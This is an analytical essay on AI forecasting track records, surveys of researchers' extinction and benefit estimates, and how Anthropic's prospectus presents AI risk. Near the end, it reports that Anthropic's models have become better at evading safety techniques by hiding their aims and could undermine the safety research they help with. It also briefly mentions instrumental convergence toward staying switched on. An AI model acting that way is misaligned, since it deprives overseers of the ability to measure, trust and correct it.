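| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the two groups' forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50.

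Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts didn't clearly beat it. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules predict these well. Even so, anyone who predicts a sharp break from a trend should have to explain why.

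An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. From 2021 to 2023 he collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, and the real score on MATH was in "the far right tail" of what forecasters thought possible. His own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. AI researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Their usual skill may depend on the past being a good guide and dramatic change being rare.

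The current panel has also underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, about five years earlier than predicted. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

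In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the level when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks. At 50% reliability, the same model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, so a forecast can depend heavily on the success rate it requires.

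The largest surprise may be in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof stands, it came about 14 years before the deadline. That would be consistent with the 60% forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it so soon.

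*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable ones were coming true at roughly 65% of the forecast speed, while most of the others were on schedule. At that speed, an event forecast for two years after publication would take about three. They were grading their own work, and the scenario's most dramatic events were forecast for later years, so the results are encouraging but limited evidence for their method.

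Kokotajlo's earlier record is better known. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That is impressive, though people naturally remember the scenario that came closest and forget the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction.

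### The leaders' dated predictions

In November 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice, however, applied to the whole job. Even if AI reads scans better, radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility.

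Amodei made a more precise prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That October he said that 90% was already true inside Anthropic. But the company later said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its own software in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was over 90% by November. By that measure, AI probably took between 14 and 20 months to reach 90%, and that was at a company that uses AI unusually heavily. AI's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits shortly before Amodei spoke, so he was still closer to the truth than anyone who thought it would stay small.

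His prediction about half of entry-level office jobs can't be checked until 2030. Among the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. This fits a decline in entry-level work, but some panellists blamed the economy rather than AI. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040, about half its 2023 level.

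Altman wrote in June 2025 that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. The mathematical results OpenAI published that October are good evidence that he was right. He also set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it, so a miss wouldn't prove him wrong. When the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI in about two and a half years, Altman thought AI could do it sooner.

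In March 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The first prediction was wrong, at least in any ordinary sense of "smarter", since the best models were still failing at parts of office work in late 2026. He had made a similar mistake in 2019, when he promised more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis within about a year. The 2029 prediction can't be checked yet.

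These cases are too few and too famous to score the leaders fairly, and most lack the probability needed to calculate a Brier score. But the leaders mostly expected effects on jobs and daily life too soon, while the experts expected test results later than they came. Both can happen at once, because a test measures what AI can do, while replacing a worker also takes reliability, customers' trust and often a change in the law. In HotNews.ro's report on the revised AI Futures dates, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, spoke of the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

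### From capability to net benefit

Judging whether AI will be good for the world requires predicting how people will use it, who will gain, what will go wrong and what would have happened without it. Correctly predicting that AI will win a mathematics competition does not show that someone can do this. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, and the most accurate quarter of forecasters did not hold clearly different views from the least accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to believe the pessimists because they predicted rapid progress, or the optimists because nothing terrible has happened yet.

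The panel has at least forecast benefits and dangers under the same assumptions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these medians from June and July 2026, shown here with the catastrophe estimates from the previous survey:

| Experts' median forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
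| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress adds ten years to life expectancy and eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, and each person lost 40 years, the expected loss from the extra risk would be 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 years per person. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be about four months. The ten-year gain is larger than either loss, but the comparison overstates the case for rapid progress. The gain is for Americans in 2100, when most people now alive will be dead, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born.

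Forecasters also expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Yet in most groups and scenarios they expected average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. If they are right, the benefits of even rapid progress will look small when measured by life satisfaction rather than by health or income.

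In the institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. No one has yet scored a forecast of this kind, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers will be able to count deaths and measure incomes in 2046, but they will have to estimate what those numbers would have been without AI. The panel's paired forecasts have the same problem, because progress will be slow, rapid or something in between, and nobody will observe the alternatives.

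## What surveys of researchers and the public find

Most AI researchers in large surveys expect AI to do more good than harm, and many of the same people see a serious chance of disaster. The heads of AI companies are therefore not unusual in holding both beliefs. How large researchers think the danger is remains less clear, because their estimates depend on who replies and how the question is worded.

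### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey, in which the median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It defined HLMI as able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than the AI Impacts definition.

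The 2016 round had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their median probabilities for the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity: 20% extremely good, 25% good on balance, 20% neutral, 10% bad on balance and 5% extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half of the respondents put the chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was broadly correct at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%.

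In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 responded. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those who thought bad outcomes were more likely were also uncertain, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

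AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest such survey at the time. This must be a mistake, because the 2023 round was much larger. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

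These researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across the three versions of this question that AI Impacts asked, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers also estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

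The respondents disagreed about the best pace for AI development. When AI Impacts asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted more of. They worried most about dangers that don't require superhuman AI. For example, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

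All these answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate the attack on Hugging Face and most of the other incidents that have since alarmed developers, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to those incidents.

### Why the median and the mean are so far apart

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the most general version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. For example, if ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The last two answers would account for about three-quarters of the mean.

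The median describes a typical researcher. The mean makes more sense for calculating expected value if every respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the people who expect the worst. In the three-outcome example used to explain expected value, the break-even risk was 6%. The 2023 median is just below that and the mean is far above it, so the same survey could support building AI if we use the median, or refusing to build it if we use the mean.

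A set of medians may not match any one person's opinion. The five medians from 2016, for example, add up to only 80%, although the probabilities have to total 100%.

Some critics suspect that researchers who rarely think in probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. This would distort the median much more than the mean. In the example above, changing every answer of 5% or less to zero lowers the median to zero but the mean only to 14.5%.

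Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. If nobody chooses a number between 5% and 10%, the median moves from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. In 2024, that share was 51% across the three versions.

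### Surveys that ask about attitudes

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers about their hopes, worries and responsibilities, because they thought that asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They picked authors at random from AI papers on a popular preprint site, emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies.

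In this survey, 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweigh the risks or are balanced by them, and 9% said the risks are greater. The 87% doesn't show how many researchers expect a net benefit, because it includes those who think the benefits and risks are equal. But the survey shows that few researchers in 2024 thought AI was doing, or would do, more harm than good.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. No single concern dominated the 3,718 replies:

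- Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.
- Existential risk came to 3.4%.
- The researchers counted the alignment and control of AI separately, at 4.0%, and human disempowerment at 1.0%.

Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together make up at most 8.4% of the replies. This is much less than the 51% in the AI Impacts survey who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, but the results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still think more about other things. The open question shows what researchers think about most, which is a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is.

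Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who did were more likely than others to want AI developers to go as fast as possible, and to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't agree). Many leading developers also move fast while fearing the risks, but these group averages don't show whether the same researchers held both views.

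O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey in which Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high. Another 20.6% were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and most of the rest had no clear pattern of views. Among the public, 21.2% saw both as high and only 4.4% were simply positive.

The most recent poll is much smaller. The trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat bad one and 9.7% an extremely bad one. Almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, and about a quarter believed AI could already improve itself with little human help. With 103 people, chance alone could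 move a result near 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the poll can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions more than once and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This lets them learn from each other without the loudest person dominating, but their final answers are no longer independent.

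The MIT AI Risk Initiative used this method with 272 experts in 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts estimated a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

Because either deaths or financial damage would count, an AI system could meet the financial threshold without causing close to a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The damage that Amodei fears from a group of AI agents could also meet the financial threshold without that many deaths. The experts' 10% is therefore a much less extreme claim than Hinton's 10% for human extinction, although NDTV quotes both in the same article. The experts' figure also assumes that nobody adds safeguards,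 so their overall estimate would be lower if they expect some.

The study's experts also judged which groups are most exposed to AI's dangers and who should deal with them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into an obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and how much someone causes the harm. These can apply to different people. A hospital that buys a faulty AI system has a duty to protect its patients, but the developer may be the only one able to fix it.

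### How the public's views differ

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults in 2024. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in spring 2026, experts gave almost the same answer, but the public was much more positive, at 42%. People who agree to answer regular surveys about AI may be more interested in it than most Americans.

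O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. In that survey, 57% of the public thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 28% thought that the risks were greater. The two groups agreed on the three most common harms, which were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But they disagreed about the benefits, as 36% of the public didn't believe that AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those who worked in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

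The public and researchers seem to disagree more about the good outcomes of AI than about the bad ones. The public may also expect AI to do less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%, according to Portfolio. Worse customer service was the British public's fourth most common complaint, and a person who expects that from AI will accept less risk than one who expects it to cure cancer.

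*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) reports a small 2025 survey in which both groups were much more pessimistic. It compared 76 practitioners (academics and people in the AI industry) with 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 77% expected a negative effect in the longer term, compared with 46% and 51% of practitioners. More than a fifth of the practitioners said AI brought no net benefit in any of the listed areas, which included healthcare and research.

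A sample of 76 is small, but chance can't explain the difference between the 51% here and the 9% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. The wording may explain part of it, since people can dislike AI's effect on society and still think its benefits match its risks. Recruitment probably explains more. Loakman and Lin found respondents through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey answers, and encouraged them to pass the survey on, which can easily attract people with strong opinions. Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners who think AI is harmful may stay in the field to improve it, which is close to the reason Anthropic's founders gave for starting the company.

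Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for surveying only Americans and for relying on a standing panel. But Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, so the panel should represent American adults much better than volunteers from social media represent any population.

Campaigners also commission polls. NDTV reports one by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In it, 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI development or slow it down, and 65% wanted American companies to hold back even if China didn't agree to do the same. The institute's position doesn't make its results wrong, but the 83% combines supporters of two different policies.

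| Survey | Date of answers | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third round | 2023 | 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, fourth round, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers | Balance of risks and benefits | 87% benefits greater or equal, 9% risks greater |
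| Pew, in Portfolio | 2024 | 1,013 experts, over 5,000 American adults | Effect on the United States over 20 years | Positive: 56% of experts, 17% of adults |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | 76 practitioners, 212 members of the public | Long-term effect on society | Negative: 51% of practitioners, 77% of the public |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, in NDTV | Published 2026 | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years without more safeguards | 10% |
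| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers | Long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% good, 29.1% bad |

### Who gets an invitation and who answers

Both of the largest surveys sample people who publish papers, which leaves out most of the engineers, managers and policy staff who decide how companies build and release AI. It also leaves out many researchers at the leading developers, because these companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts uses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these researchers are probably under-represented. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

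Surveying more researchers who work for AI developers might raise or lower the estimates. Those who see unreleased models may be more worried than academics, or more optimistic because they chose to work on the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people could expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

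Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers of a small survey asked attendees an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The attendees' median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from self-selection, since the respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

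Critics of AI Impacts suspect a milder form of the same problem, in which worried researchers are more likely to reply. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this rate is normal for a survey of its kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started their survey. Counting only the replies they analysed gives about 4%, the figure Grace uses when she compares the two surveys.

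A low response rate does no harm if the people who stay silent think like those who answer. Grace gives several reasons to believe that they mostly do:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention danger. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.
- Hardly anyone left when the questions turned to extinction. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.
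- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety specialists can't have made up much of the sample.
- Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

The last of these is the best evidence, because people who have barely thought about the dangers of AI are unlikely to have answered the survey to warn about them. Grace also notes that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the danger, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimates.

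The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction, if researchers who find the whole subject absurd ignore the invitation. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might account for 10% of those who didn't reply. Out of every 100 people invited in 2023, 15 replied and 85 didn't, so about 8.5 would be sceptics of this kind. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other 91.5 people resemble the respondents, the true median is the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to Grace, that answer is also 5%, so the median would not change.

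The 10% median from 2024 depends more on who replied. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have had a lower median. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds, so a slight change in who replied could explain part of the apparent rise in concern.

AI Impacts randomly gives each question to only some of the respondents, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. This is why fewer than half of the respondents answered a particular extinction question. Some people wrongly conclude that the rest refused, but about 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one of the question's three versions.

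### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks a separate group of respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They are decades apart:

| Round | Even odds for all tasks (HLMI) | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
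|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows why the answers to the two questions differ. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job they think will be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind them of obstacles they overlook when asked about "tasks". They may also imagine employers replacing everyone, although the question is only about whether machines could do the work. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science.

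A smaller change to the question also has a large effect. AI Impacts gives half of the respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives the other half a year and asks for the probability. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years. Researchers evidently don't have a precise date in mind until they are asked, and the form of the question affects their answer.

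These differences matter a great deal for a judgement about the next ten years. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, but when asked about every occupation, they gave a 10% chance only by 2037. Going by the answers about tasks, very powerful AI has a reasonable chance of arriving early in the decade, but going by those about occupations, it would probably come too late to bring its benefits or dangers within that period.

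Wording also affected answers to the extinction questions, though less. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

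Grace replies that AI Impacts looks for these effects on purpose. Most surveys ask each question in only one way, so they can't show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asks in several ways, reports the differences, and keeps its questions nearly identical from one round to the next. That makes its trends more reliable than its dates. The dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024, which is good evidence that researchers expect faster progress than they used to, even though the two dates are still 56 years apart.

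### Does building AI teach people what it will do to society?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such predictions at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain the respondents' views are. They add that people close to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed.

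Grace and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and say that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Researchers can be very wrong even on technical questions. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. If Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, it took three years.

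Predicting AI's effect on society also requires knowledge of other subjects. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge whether training can produce systems that reliably follow instructions, but may know little about how quickly hospitals adopt new treatments, whether voters would accept mass unemployment, or how governments behave when a rival seems ahead. Economists and political scientists know more about those things, but neither of the two largest surveys was designed to include them.

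AI researchers may not know the main arguments about catastrophic risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

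Field's result could mean that people become worried when they learn the arguments, or that worried people seek them out. It also seems to conflict with Grace's finding that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance when surveyed, and then doesn't think about it again, would fit both results.

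Grace defends the surveys by arguing that people used to say nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and thousands of answers show that this is false. Like Scott Alexander, she also argues that AI policy depends on guesses anyway, and she adds that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. The first argument is convincing even if the researchers' estimates are inaccurate. The second supports studying the danger, but not using 5% or 18% in a calculation whose answer changes at 6%.

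### The views of developers' own staff

None of these surveys measured the anonymous views of leaders and staff at the leading developers. The nearest substitute is the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They signed publicly and gave no probabilities. The list of signatories doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, never saw the letter, or agreed but didn't want their employer to know.

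An anonymous survey could fill that gap. For example, an outside organisation could put AI Impacts' extinction question to every researcher at Anthropic. A median answer of either 1% or 40% would change how people read Amodei's public estimate of 25%. The survey would also show whether staff who work on safety give very different answers from those who make the models more capable.

Existing surveys provide only limited evidence about the views of people at the leading AI developers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry. But they worked at companies of every kind, not just the few that train the most capable models. Loakman and Lin collected little personal information so that respondents could contradict their employers' public positions without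 fear. Only 33 people from the AI industry replied, and the published results combine them with the academics.

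## How money, law and audience shape what developers say

Nobody has anonymously surveyed the leaders of AI companies, but we can compare what they tell people who want different things from them. Investors want growth, recruits often want a purpose, and politicians want reassurance or a reason to act. Anthropic is the best company to study because it spoke to all three groups in 2026, and American law made it publish much of what it told investors.

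### What Anthropic told different audiences

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the prospectus's warning about existential risk, and the Associated Press quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, also in the prospectus. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes a video Amodei made for investors.

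| Speaker | Audience | On the dangers | On the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | General readers | "Deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for such power | A better life for everyone, once people have dealt with the risks |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | The public, on X | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Investors, in the prospectus | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "existential risks" | Cures within reach and much faster growth, "if managed well" |
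| The founders, October 2026 | Investors, in the letter | AI "can be used for ill as well as good" | Anthropic exists largely to help the world gain them |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Investors, in the video | Anthropic must manage them carefully | "An age of miracles", "if we do this right" |

Some of these statements are much more direct about the danger than others, though they don't contradict each other. Hubinger said what he believed and gave a number. The prospectus sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves open whether the company shares the concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought it was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. But Anthropic also told investors that it takes a "different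 approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic was less cautious about how important AI will be. It wrote that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", and attached conditions only to its claim that the transformation could be good.

The statements about recursive self-improvement are harder to reconcile. Amodei wants legal limits on how fast it proceeds, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making it the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race while its rivals do. But its shareholders have then invested in a plan that its own policy proposals would restrict.

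### Why a long list of risks is weak evidence

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the important risks of the investment. If it misstates or leaves out an important fact, buyers can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between the offer price and the later, lower price. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $63 because of a danger that the prospectus had left out, buyers could claim up to 980 million × $20 = $19.6 billion.

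Adding another page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison. Courts are also less likely to punish a company for an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompany it. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to write long lists of warnings, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are common.

Amodei's earlier statements made this warning especially hard to leave out. He had said in public that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, and after an accident, shareholders could have asked why the prospectus didn't mention it. Even a chief executive who had never believed his own warnings would have needed to print them. A standard formula shows how much this weakens the evidence:

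Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's leaders seriously fear extinction. If leaders who fear it would print the warning 95% of the time, and leaders who don't would print it 80% of the time on their lawyers' advice, seeing the warning raises that probability to only 54%.

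We learn little more from the number of pages. Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, or 28%, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, gave 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%. The same law applied to both, so it can't explain the whole difference. But most of Anthropic's 93 pages have nothing to do with extinction. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists, among other risks, dependence on chips from Taiwan and on cloud providers that sell competing models. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) describes an earlier draft with 80 pages of risks out of 261. The final version was longer but gave a slightly smaller share of its pages to risk.

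Some passages are more informative because they are specific and make the product look worse. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic accordingly admitted that people "have" got around its safeguards and might do so again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, and could undermine it by behaving badly. An employee or regulator could contradict these claims if they were false, which nobody could do with a statement that AI might be catastrophic.

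A warning about extinction also gives investors little reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic shares, because someone who dies in a catastrophe loses no more by owning one than the other. The risk of a smaller disaster that leads to lawsuits gives them a much better reason, and Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a disaster. Investors still paid more than the planned $70 to $78 a share. The company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion that some had expected, but Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes this to a general fall in AI shares.

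#### OpenAI's unpublished risk factors

OpenAI has no comparable public document. It had submitted a confidential draft by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that OpenAI can keep the risk section private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, and that Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027.

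The nearest substitute is a document OpenAI gave investors in its early 2026 funding round. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* summarises the document's warnings about dependence on Microsoft, a conflict that might cut off chips from Taiwan, and lawsuits, including some over suicides. The summary doesn't mention extinction, but the document might. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning about Microsoft standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years. Anthropic could say the same about much of its own list.

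### Sincere belief and private conversations

If developers' leaders believe their warnings, they should say much the same in private as in public. They should sound more frightened in public if they are advertising how powerful their products are, and more frightened in private if they are holding back to avoid trouble.

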